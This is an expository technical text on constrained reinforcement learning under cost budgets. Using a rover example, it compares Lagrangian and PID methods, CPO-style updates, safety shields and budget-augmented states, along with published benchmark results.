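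The conditions can also fail. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, no policy can stay strictly below the limit. If the limit is impossible to meet, such as 1.5 units for the rover, the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising and the rover still overspends. Ding and colleagues note that designers often cannot tell in advance whether their limits are feasible. Their method relaxes a limit during training, at a penalty the designer specifies, until the reward gained by relaxing it further no longer justifies the penalty. A duality gap can also open when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a probability can lie anywhere in a range, and the gap disappears only when the range shrinks to a single value.

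Using a neural network creates a gap too. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a multiple of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, dividing by $1-\gamma$ multiplies $\epsilon$ by 100. They call this gap "almost zero" if the network is flexible enough, but acknowledge that most networks used in practice are not, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

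Even with a duality gap of zero, the current policy can exceed the budget. The theorem establishes only that two optimal values are equal. Paternain and colleagues also prove that the bound $D(\lambda)$ converges during training, but this does not imply that the policy does. At $\lambda = 1.8$, the rover's bound is 4.2, only 5% above the optimum of 4, yet the policy for that multiplier always drives fast and overspends by 1 unit.

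The rover can have exactly the right Lagrange multiplier and still exceed its budget. Ding and colleagues call this kind of failure the "scalarization fallacy". *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) spells out the overly optimistic conclusion that people can draw from zero duality gap, which is that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one apart from the "relatively simple task" of finding the right multipliers.

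Lagrangian methods can work as the theory suggests when the problem is small enough. Paternain and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The unsafe bridge was on the shorter route, and the agent's chance of using it was limited to 1%. When they computed the best route exactly for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they instead made one small policy update for each value, as deep methods do, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases.

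### When the price reacts too late

The price depends on past overspending, so it lags behind the agent's behaviour. Suppose the rover changes its policy gradually and drives fast with probability $p$ in each stage. Its expected reward is $2 + 4p$ and its expected cost is $2 + 2p$. If the policy and the price both follow their gradients at the same speed, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 4 - 2\lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = 2p - 1.$$

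The solution circles around $p = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$ without reaching them. While $p$ is above 0.5, the rover overspends and $\lambda$ rises, so $\lambda$ peaks only when $p$ has fallen back to 0.5. By then $\lambda$ is too high, so $p$ keeps falling and the rover underspends.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found this pattern in deep reinforcement learning. On DoggoButton1, a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the Lagrange multiplier oscillated throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind. They recognised this as typical of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error. A thermostat of this kind would keep heating a warm room because the room had been cold earlier.

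Engineers usually fix such a controller by adding a proportional term, which reacts to the current error, and a derivative term, which reacts to how fast the error is changing. The combination is PID control. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the price. In the rover's case, adding a proportional term of strength $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + 4\beta\,\frac{dx}{dt} + 4x = 0, \qquad x = p - 0.5.$$

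This is the equation of a spring with friction. The proportional term provides the friction, and without it the rover's policy oscillates forever. With $\beta = 1$, the policy settles at the optimum as fast as possible without oscillating. The derivative term can anticipate a violation, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

Updating the Lagrange multiplier faster is a less reliable solution, because proofs that Lagrangian methods converge have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that this slower change may mean many rounds of overspending before the penalty takes full effect.

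CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation) keeps the ordinary price update and adds a temporary surcharge while the agent is over budget. The effective price is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(J_c - d,\,0)}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert^2},$$

where $\nabla J_c$ measures how strongly the cost responds to changes in the network's weights. The formula comes from finding the smallest change in the weights that would bring the cost back to the limit. If the cost is very sensitive to the weights, a small change is enough, so the surcharge is small. The designer chooses $\alpha$, the fraction of the overspend that the correction aims to remove. For example, an always-fast rover would need to lower $p$ by 0.5, and with $\alpha = 0.85$ the correction aims for 0.425. The surcharge vanishes once the agent is within budget, so it does not change the solution of the original problem.

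*CSPO* compared the method with 11 others on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, each with an average cost limit of 25 and five training runs. In PointGoal, a simulated robot drives to goals while avoiding hazards. In Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated walker earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost for moving too fast. The table gives the average number of rounds the agent needed to return to budget after a violation, followed by the reward and average cost near the end of training. APPO is an earlier method that adds a penalty for overspending without adjusting it for sensitivity.

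| Method | PointGoal: rounds to recover | PointGoal: reward (cost) | Ant: rounds to recover | Ant: reward (cost) | HalfCheetah: rounds to recover | HalfCheetah: reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.1 | 21.8 (22.0) | 14.0 | 3,134 (24.3) | 26.3 | 1,841 (24.6) |
| PPO with PID | 6.5 | 6.4 (25.1) | 8.9 | 3,190 (25.3) | 9.3 | 2,798 (24.2) |
| APPO | 4.1 | 23.1 (24.3) | 4.6 | 2,961 (24.5) | 3.2 | 1,771 (23.1) |
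| CSPO | 3.1 | 23.8 (23.7) | 5.2 | 3,232 (24.5) | 8.2 | 2,008 (15.5) |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks. On most of them, APPO was faster than CSPO or almost as fast, which suggests that much of the gain comes from penalizing overspending immediately rather than from the adjustment for sensitivity. The adjustment may do more to preserve reward, since CSPO earned more reward than APPO on all three tasks in the table. On HalfCheetah, however, PID earned far more than either.

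Faster recovery does not always mean fewer violations. On Ant, CSPO had about 123 violations per training run and PPO-Lagrangian had 122. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, CSPO had 13 and PPO-Lagrangian had 83. CSPO also adds a setting to tune, $\alpha$, which was 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. An automatic rule for choosing $\alpha$ controlled cost about as well but did not consistently improve reward.

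The evidence for PID is mixed. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. In the later CSPO experiments, PID recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of nine tasks, but its reward collapsed on several navigation tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and a basic Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. PID seems to solve the oscillation problem in principle, but it adds settings that may not transfer between tasks.

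### When the cost critic is wrong

The policy update depends on the critic's estimate of how much of the budget each action will use. Suppose the rover has so far driven fast only on easy ground. Its critic then estimates that driving fast uses 1 unit, the same as driving slowly. The penalty is therefore the same for both actions, and the rover prefers to drive fast whatever the value of $\lambda$. Measured overspending can raise $\lambda$, but this has no effect until the critic has learned from some stages where driving fast uses more.

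A higher Lagrange multiplier can compensate for a less extreme error. If the critic estimates that driving fast uses 1.4 units instead of 2, the rover slows down only when the multiplier exceeds 5. But the same multiplier applies to every action, so raising it to offset an error about one action makes the agent too cautious about others.

Improving the policy can make this problem worse. Yang et al. (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, study estimates of which states are safe, meaning that the agent can still avoid a violation from them. As the policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so the estimates become less accurate and the policy becomes less safe. They add a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the main one, and correct for its unrepresentative data. The method had the fewest violations in their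 Safety Gymnasium experiments, but it deliberately causes violations during training, so it makes most sense in a simulator.

PID and CSPO do not solve this problem, because neither gives the critic better data. CSPO depends more on cost estimates than a basic Lagrangian method does, since it needs the gradient of the cost to set its surcharge. *CSPO* acknowledges that this gradient can be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly.

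### Keeping to the budget during training

A Lagrangian method normally starts to correct overspending only after it happens. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe the method in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* as a remedy applied after the violation. An alternative is to check the cost of each policy update before making it.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced the best-known method of this kind, CPO, in 2017. In each round, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward advantage that keeps estimated cost within the budget and stays in a "trust region" close to the old policy, where the estimates are reasonably reliable. To make this search tractable, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights, and the distance between policies as quadratic. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO ignores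 reward for that round and reduces cost as quickly as it can.

In theory this nearly guarantees that every policy meets the constraint, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the approximations and cost estimates are. In *CSPO*'s experiments, CPO ended training above the limit of 25 on Hopper and on three of the four navigation tasks, with average costs between 26.9 and 33.3. Its updates are also slower to compute, because CPO must estimate the curvature of the trust region and then test successively smaller steps until one is acceptable.

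*SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) is designed to make steady progress toward the budget instead of trying to satisfy it in every round. It splits each update into two parts. The algorithm first computes better action probabilities directly, ignoring what the network can represent, in a way that guarantees they move closer to meeting the constraints. It then trains the network to imitate them. For an always-fast rover with a budget of 3 units, the first target might be an average of 3.5 units, then 3.25, and so on. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* had earlier used a similar two-part update, in which the first part directly finds the best action probabilities that satisfy the constraint.

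Mattick and colleagues prove that this kind of incremental process converges to the set of safe policies. They report that it makes training more stable, especially early on, when the agent has little information about the limits. Even their simplest algorithm matched or outperformed highly tuned alternatives in difficult environments. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within budget throughout training, since an agent that starts over budget can remain over it for several rounds while its overspending shrinks.

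*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) takes a related approach to tasks with a cost limit of zero. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and the algorithm uses any remaining room to improve reward. Requiring only part of the reduction makes sense for these tasks because insisting on full compliance at once can produce an agent that does almost nothing.

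### When the average is the wrong target

An expected budget limits only average use, so individual runs may exceed it however the Lagrange multiplier is adjusted. With an expected budget of 3 units, a rover that tosses a fair coin before each stage is optimal, but it uses more than 3 units in about 44% of runs.

*Saute RL* reports costs during training on the CarGoal task. The average cost was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with a basic Lagrangian method and 16.8 with CPO. The worst 10% of PID runs had costs of at least 48, and the worst 1% had costs of at least 83. For the basic method, these thresholds were 51 and 64, so PID had a lower average cost but a higher threshold for the worst 1% of runs.

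An expected total also does not show how the cost builds up within a run. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, note that it does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring the longest sequence of consecutive unsafe steps in each run, averaged over runs. On this measure, a robot that brushes past a hazard ten times scores better than one that sits in it for ten steps. The measure helps identify dangerous behaviour, but a designer who needs every run to stay within budget has to change the constraint itself.

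### When a basic Lagrangian method is good enough

Lagrangian methods remain popular despite these faults. They add one multiplier per constraint and a cost critic to an existing algorithm, and they work with large neural networks. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better, although CPO has stronger theory.

Lagrangian methods can also produce good final policies. In the CSPO experiments, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on both Ant and PointGoal, earning 97% and 92% as much reward as CSPO, respectively. On Hopper, it earned only 607 compared with CSPO's 1,692, so good results are not dependable without tuning.

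The harm from overspending depends largely on where the agent trains. In a simulator, a violation during training does no harm, and an engineer can train for as long as necessary, test the saved policies and deploy one that meets the limit. If the limit applies to average spending, a well-tuned Lagrangian method may be enough. Overspending is a bigger problem for a robot that learns on a real battery, because it uses real charge each time it overspends while the Lagrange multiplier adjusts.

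## Why is blocking unsafe actions not enough for a budget?

A robot that learns on a real battery needs protection before it exceeds its energy budget. The most direct protection is a shield, which checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break a safety rule. With an accurate model, a shield can enforce a hard budget from the first step of training. It works less well when the limit is an average or a probability, because a single action rarely breaks such a limit by itself. Whether the action is acceptable depends on what the agent does at other times and in other runs.

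### How a classical shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Building the shield takes four steps:

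1. Write the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. If $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step", the rule begins
$$G(\text{level} > 0) \wedge G(\text{level} < 100) \wedge G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \to XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big).$$
The last part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more seconds. A matching clause covers opening.
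2. Build an abstract model of the environment. It must include every way the water level could change, but not how likely each change is. It can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the heater.
3. Combine the rule and the model into a game between the agent and the environment, which for the tank has 602 states. Then work backwards to find the dangerous states. Start with the states that break the rule, add every state from which the environment can force a move into this set whatever the agent does, and repeat until there is nothing to add.
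4. At each step, allow only actions that are certain to avoid the dangerous states.

The finished shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents all violations if the model covers everything the environment can do. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, since any action it blocks could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

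The same method works for the rover with a hard budget of 4 units, as long as the model tracks the remaining charge. Starting the second stage with no charge is dangerous, because even driving slowly uses 1 unit. Driving fast in the first stage leaves either 3 units or 1, so the shield allows it. The shield only has to block driving fast in the second stage when 1 unit is left. The rover can then earn 5, the most any policy can earn under this budget.

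### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield treats a one-in-a-million chance of a violation the same as a certainty. If a sensor could fail at any moment, there may be no action it can allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing risks instead. For each action $a$ in state $s$, their shield computes $p(s,a)$, the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It allows the action if

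$$\delta \cdot p(s,a) \le \min_{a'} p(s,a').$$

With $\delta = 1$, the agent may take only the safest actions. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may take actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. Because the test compares each action with the safest one, the agent always has at least one action available.

Jansen and colleagues tested this "δ-shield" on the arcade game Pac-Man. They used games in small mazes to learn how the ghosts move, then computed the chance of being caught within the next ten steps. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its score. The ghosts could gradually surround Pac-Man, and a shield with a ten-step horizon could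 not prevent this. A longer horizon has problems too, because errors in the learned model accumulate and the chance of eventually being caught is often close to 1.

A relative test also allows no risk when one action is perfectly safe. If the rover has 1 unit left before the second stage, driving slowly has no risk and driving fast has a 50% risk, so any $\delta$ above zero blocks driving fast. The rover earns 5, but it could earn 5.4 if the probability of overspending were limited to 10% instead.

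### How permitted risks add up

More seriously, an agent can break the limit while taking only permitted actions. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability. Their shield evaluates each action as if the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, but nothing makes the agent careful. Even if the agent then acts carelessly, the shield evaluates the next action the same way.

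*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., 2025) illustrates this with a four-step problem. At each step, the agent can take action A, which is safe, or action B, which has a 10% risk of ending in a violation. The limit is a 10% risk over all four steps, so the agent can take B only once. A shield could allow B whenever the agent could still keep its risk from that point on within 10%. But once the agent has taken B without a violation, its risk from that point on is again zero if it takes only A, so the shield allows B again. An agent that takes B at every step has a violation in $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$ of runs.

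With more steps, much smaller risks become serious. If an agent takes a risk $p$ at each of $n$ steps, the probability of at least one violation is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A risk of 1% at each of 100 steps gives $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$.

One solution is to divide the limit equally between the steps. To keep the total risk over 100 steps to 1%, the shield could allow 0.01% at each step. This is safe, but it would stop an agent from taking a single 1% risk when that is most valuable and no risk at the other steps. In the four-step problem, an equal share is 2.5% per step, which rules out B.

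Another solution is to allow B only if the agent has not taken it before. Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of past risks even when nothing went wrong. The last objection has some merit if the aim is to make the best decision from now on. But if the limit is on the share of runs that end in a violation, the risks that the agent survived have to count. Other runs may have failed at the first B, and those failures have already used up the allowance.

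Judging each moment separately can also make a shield too strict. The rover has 1 unit left before the second stage in only half of its runs, so it can accept a 20% risk of overspending at that point and still meet an overall limit of 10%. If the shield applied the 10% limit at that point, the rover could drive fast there only 20% of the time instead of 40%, and would earn 5.2 instead of 5.4. The shield has to account for how likely the rover was to get into this situation, as well as what might happen next.

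### Blocking actions under an average budget

Blocking suits an expected budget even less, because every action may be acceptable some of the time. The delivery robot's best policy is to take the toll bridge with a probability of about 35% each time it is at the depot. A shield that blocks the bridge leaves the whole budget unspent, while one that allows it lets the robot cross in every run and spend one toll per run, when its budget is half a toll.

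Blocking every action that might take a single run over budget can be too cautious when the budget applies to the average over runs. Suppose the rover has an average budget of 3 units. Driving fast may use all 3 units in one stage, and the other stage needs at least 1 more, so the shield would have to block driving fast in both stages. The rover would then use only 2 of its 3 units and earn a reward of 2, while the best policy for the average budget earns 4.

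A shield can avoid part of this problem by restricting the probability that the agent chooses an action, instead of blocking the action. For example, it could let the robot take the bridge with a probability of at most 35%. But calculating that limit requires solving the constrained problem first.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) examines how good a shield for a probability limit can be. An ideal shield would be safe, meaning that any agent stays within the limit when the shield is on, and fully permissive, meaning that it never interferes with an agent whose policy already meets the limit.

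A classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some problem with only five states has no shield with both properties.

Suppose the agent starts each run by entering either a left or a right room, with equal probability. In each room it can take a safe action or one that always causes a violation, and at most 50% of runs may have a violation. An agent that takes the unsafe action only in the left room, or only in the right room, meets this limit. An agent that takes it in both rooms exceeds the limit because every run has a violation.

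Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the bad action. If the shield blocks it, it may be interfering with an agent that would have been safe in the right room. If the shield allows it, it must block the bad action in the right room, where it may be interfering with an agent that would have been safe in the left. The limit applies across all the agent's possible runs, but the shield observes only one. A better algorithm cannot solve this problem because one run does not show what the agent would have done in the other room.

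Heck and colleagues describe several ways to give up one of the two properties:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have been as safe as possible in every situation it did not reach. It never interferes with an agent that meets the limit, but in the example it allows the bad action in both rooms.
- A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those situations. It is always safe, but it blocks the bad action in both rooms and so leaves the whole 50% allowance unused. In the experiments it allowed no more than a classical shield.
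- A saturated shield is safe and could not allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. One such shield allows the bad action only in the left room, and another allows it only in the right.

The δ-shield has none of these guarantees. For any $\delta$ and any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which it allows an action that makes the limit impossible to meet, and others in which it blocks actions even though no policy could break the limit.

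The impossibility result assumes the shield has no information about the agent's plans. Some newer shields avoid this limitation by requiring the agent to declare how it will divide its risk allowance among the situations it might reach next.

### What a guarantee costs

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for finding one. They start with a classical shield and extend it. When the agent proposes a choice that the shield blocks, they add it if even the riskiest policy the extended shield permits would stay within the limit. An offline version learns from a log of earlier runs. An online version updates the shield after each run, because updating during a run would approve the bad action in whichever room the agent entered.

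They compared these shields on several simulated tasks. In the power-management task, a device has to serve as many requests as it can before its battery runs out. The other tasks in the table are crossing a slippery corridor and delivering packages by drone. The agents in the table maximise reward and disregard safety. Each cell gives the probability of a violation, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The δ-shield is a variant that uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio.

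| Shield | Power management (limit 5%) | Drone delivery (limit 20%) | Corridor (limit 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% (100%) | 24.0% (100%) | 12.5% (100%) |
| Classical | 0% (77.1%) | 0% (20.7%) | 0% (2.0%) |
| δ-shield | 47.9% (100%) | 24.0% (100%) | 12.5% (73.5%) |
| Extended online | 4.7% (83.9%) | 16.0% (53.8%) | 12.5% (93.6%) |
| Extended offline | 5.0% (84.8%) | 20.0% (65.6%) | 12.5% (96.8%) |

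The classical shield blocked 98% of the corridor agent's choices, even though the agent met its limit without a shield. On power management, by contrast, the δ-shield blocked nothing, even though the agent's risk was nearly ten times the limit. The extended shields kept the agent within the limit on all three tasks and allowed more choices than the classical shield.

However, they need a lot of data. Heck and colleagues built the offline shields from a million steps of each agent's behaviour, although 40,000 steps gave nearly the same result on most tasks. For a drone that acted at random, even a million steps did not make the offline shield more permissive than the classical one, probably because such an agent rarely repeats the same sequence of choices.

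The order in which the shield receives the choices also matters, since risks added early can leave no room in the allowance for better ones later. This is a serious weakness for a budget because the shield has no information about reward and may use the allowance on a risk that gains the agent very little. Heck and colleagues measured how many choices each shield allowed, which can be a poor guide to how much reward the agent earns.

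### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the model. If driving fast always uses 1 unit in the rover's model, the shield will allow it with 1 unit left, and the rover will exceed its budget whenever the ground is difficult. A cost critic trained only on easy ground makes the same error. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield cannot prevent a danger that is missing from its model. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because there is no way to know which actions to block without one.

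A classical shield requires only a model of which outcomes are possible, but a probabilistic shield also requires their probabilities, which usually have to be estimated from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared two shields that use such estimates, on tasks that included a version of Pac-Man. One shield treated the observed frequencies as exact. The other used a range for each probability and assumed the worst case within those ranges. The ranges were wide enough to contain all the true probabilities with 95% confidence.

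The shield that used the observed frequencies directly often failed to meet its safety limit when it had small or moderate amounts of data. The cautious shield met the limit but earned less reward until it had more data. On one Pac-Man task, the estimated risk ranges were at first so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. The measurements are fairly coarse, with 15 test runs per agent and three agents per setting, but the pattern is expected. A standard 95% range for an action's risk extends to about 31% after 10 trials without a violation, and to about 0.4% after 1,000.

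Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran these trials in a simulator, which let them try every action in every state up to 20,000 times. A robot collecting the same data on a real battery would have to take many risks before it had a shield to protect it.

### When a shield is the better choice

Shields remain the stronger method for enforcing a hard rule in an environment that engineers understand well. A shield's guarantee does not depend on how well the agent has learned, and it holds even if the agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret. A learned penalty discourages violations but cannot rule them out, during training or afterwards. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues similarly note that Lagrangian methods often work well in practice but cannot prove that the agent is safe at any given time.

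Alshiekh and colleagues showed this on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent learned from images of the screen, while the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. With the shield, the submarine never broke the oxygen rule and scored about the same as without it. In a driving task, the shielded agent never crashed, while an agent without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agent also learned faster, since it spent no time on actions that would have ended the run.

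The shield usually has to stay on after training, because an agent whose unsafe actions were always replaced may never have learned to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues found no guarantee that the agent would learn this, even if they penalised it for each correction.

Shields can also handle large problems, because the model needs to include only what matters for safety. For one Pac-Man maze, Jansen and colleagues reduced about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$ by leaving out which dots Pac-Man had eaten, then computed the shield in small pieces. A battery suits this kind of simplification if its charge is easy to measure and the maximum charge each action can use is known. An engineer could use a shield to ensure that a rover's battery never runs flat, and a Lagrange multiplier to limit how much charge the rover uses on average.

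## What changes when the agent can see its remaining budget?

A shield that protects the rover's battery has to track the charge, but the agent behind the shield may not see it. State augmentation adds the remaining budget to the agent's state. The agent can then learn to spend freely when it has plenty left and to save when it has little, and ordinary reinforcement learning can handle a hard budget. The agent still needs a reason not to overspend, usually a penalty, whose size can be difficult to choose.

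### Adding the budget to the state

Let $b$ be the remaining budget. It starts at $d$, and each step subtracts the cost $c$ of the agent's action, so the new budget is $b' = b - c$. The agent chooses its action from the pair $(s,b)$. If overspending incurs a single penalty $n$, the Bellman equation for the best policy is

$$Q(s,b,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(s,a) - n\,\mathbf{1}[b \ge 0 > b'] + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',b',a') \,\Big],$$

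where $\mathbf{1}[b \ge 0 > b']$ is 1 on the step that takes the budget below zero and 0 otherwise. The average is over the possible next states and costs. Apart from the extra variable, this is the equation for an ordinary MDP, so any algorithm that learns Q-values can work on it.

Without a battery reading, the rover's second stage is a single state, and the right action there depends on what happened in the first stage. The reading splits it into two states, each with its own best action. With a penalty of 10, the Q-values are:

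| Situation | Drive slowly | Drive fast |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage, 3 units left | 1 | 3 |
| Second stage, 1 unit left | 1 | −2 |
| First stage, 4 units left | 4 | 5 |

With 1 unit left, driving fast earns 3 but overspends half the time, so under a penalty of $n$ it is worth $3 - n/2$. Driving slowly is worth 1, which is better only if $n$ exceeds 4. The rover therefore always drives fast if the penalty is below 4, and if it is above 4, the rover follows the best policy for a hard budget and earns 5. As with a Lagrange multiplier, no penalty makes a policy in between uniquely optimal, such as the one that overspends in exactly 10% of runs.

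A rover that cannot read its battery needs a penalty above 8 before it becomes cautious. It then earns only 4.

### Sauté RL

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) implements this idea as a wrapper around the environment that tracks the remaining budget and adds it to the agent's observations. Once the budget falls below zero, the wrapper replaces the reward at every step with a fixed penalty. The learning algorithm needs almost no changes.

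Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty for overspending is infinite, the optimal policy is also the best of those that stay within budget almost surely (with probability one), provided such a policy exists. In practice the penalty must be finite, but as it grows, the optimal values approach those of the infinite case. These results concern optimal policies, so an imperfectly trained agent may still overspend.

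Each method was trained five times, and each policy was tested on 100 runs. On a pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms with the wrapper added stayed within budget in every test run, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO exceeded it in some runs. On Safety Gym navigation tasks, the wrapped agent still exceeded the budget in a few runs and earned very little reward in a few others, apparently because it put safety ahead of the task. The Lagrangian method and CPO earned more reward on average but regularly exceeded the budget.

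Sootla and colleagues also kept the penalty but hid the remaining budget from the agent. On a double-pendulum task, the agent then left much of its budget unused and earned far less reward. Hiding the budget did little harm on the simpler pendulum task, because every run started near the same position and the agent had used about the same amount by any given step. Seeing the remaining budget is therefore most useful when budget use varies a lot between runs.

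Since the budget is the starting value of a state variable, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well on budgets of 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few runs overspent. Training on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept costs within the limit more reliably.

Sauté RL does not prevent overspending during training, because the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. In a follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), Sootla and colleagues start training with a strict budget and gradually loosen it. They report that this can reduce violations during training.

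The follow-up also argues that agents often need to know their remaining budget even when the limit only has to hold on average. It gives the example of a robot that is at the crossing of two safe paths through a hazard and has to know how long it has already spent there. But in theory, this kind of budget does not require memory, so any benefit would have to come from making a good policy easier to learn.

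### How large should the penalty be?

Sootla and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 100,000 on the double pendulum, where the ordinary reward varies by at most 1 per step. Raising the penalty to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high costs. Some high-cost runs reappeared at penalties of 10,000 and above, which they attribute to numerical problems in training. The differences were small, so a wide range of penalties was acceptable on this task.

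The smallest penalty that deters a risky action depends on how likely that action is to cause overspending. The rover gains 2 by driving fast instead of slowly, so with 1 unit left, the penalty times the probability of difficult ground must exceed 2. With a probability of one half, a penalty above 4 is enough. If the ground were difficult only 1% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 200.

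Delay matters too if the agent discounts the future. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers environments with no randomness, where an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. At worst, an unsafe action earns the highest possible reward $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the violation, while a safe one earns only the lowest reward $r_{\min}$ forever. The safe action is still better if

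$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 1 and 3 and a discount factor of 0.99, $C$ has to exceed about 2.5 if the violation comes 100 steps later, and about 300 if it comes 500 steps later. This increase is a particular problem for budgets, since an agent that overspends early may not run out until much later.

Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, propose a rule that requires no tuning. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated, where a state's value is the expected future reward from that state. The penalty for an unsafe transition is the difference between the two. The rover's values range from 0 at the end of the trip to 5 at the start, so the penalty would be 5, just above the required 4.

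An earlier preprint, *ROSARL* (2023), explains the reasoning behind the rule. It derives a threshold for the penalty,

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and $D$ is the longest a run can be expected to last. The product $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ roughly measures how much reward is at stake, and the agent can estimate it from the range of its state values. $C$ is the "controllability", the smallest difference that changing policy can make to the chance of ending safely. If a change of policy may alter that chance by only one percentage point, the penalty has to be 100 times as large.

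*ROSARL* proves that with a penalty above this threshold, the best policy minimises the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever the task's rewards. But the proof requires $C > 0$, which rules out problems where two policies are equally safe from every state. The rover's problem is one of these, since driving fast and driving slowly are equally safe with 3 units left.

The practical rule also leaves out $C$. *ROSARL* argues that accidents will lower the agent's value estimates and so increase the penalty automatically. This would not help the rover if the ground were difficult only 1% of the time. Driving fast would still have a positive value on average, so the lowest state value would stay at about 0 and the penalty at about 6, far below the required 200.

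In *ROSARL*'s experiments, the rule nevertheless greatly reduced the failure rate in a robot navigation task where any collision ended the run, compared with an unconstrained agent, a Lagrangian method and CPO. The robot still learned to reach its goals, but it earned less reward and took very cautious routes. The method covers only unsafe events that end a run. Overspending can be one of these if the agent can see its budget and the run stops when the budget is exceeded. Because the rule aims for the lowest possible risk, it suits a hard budget better than one that allows some overspending.

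### Penalties for softer limits

*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) adapts penalties to limits on average cost and to chance constraints. The basic penalty is $\lambda$ times the total cost of a run and applies only to runs that exceed the budget, whereas a Lagrangian method also penalizes runs within budget.

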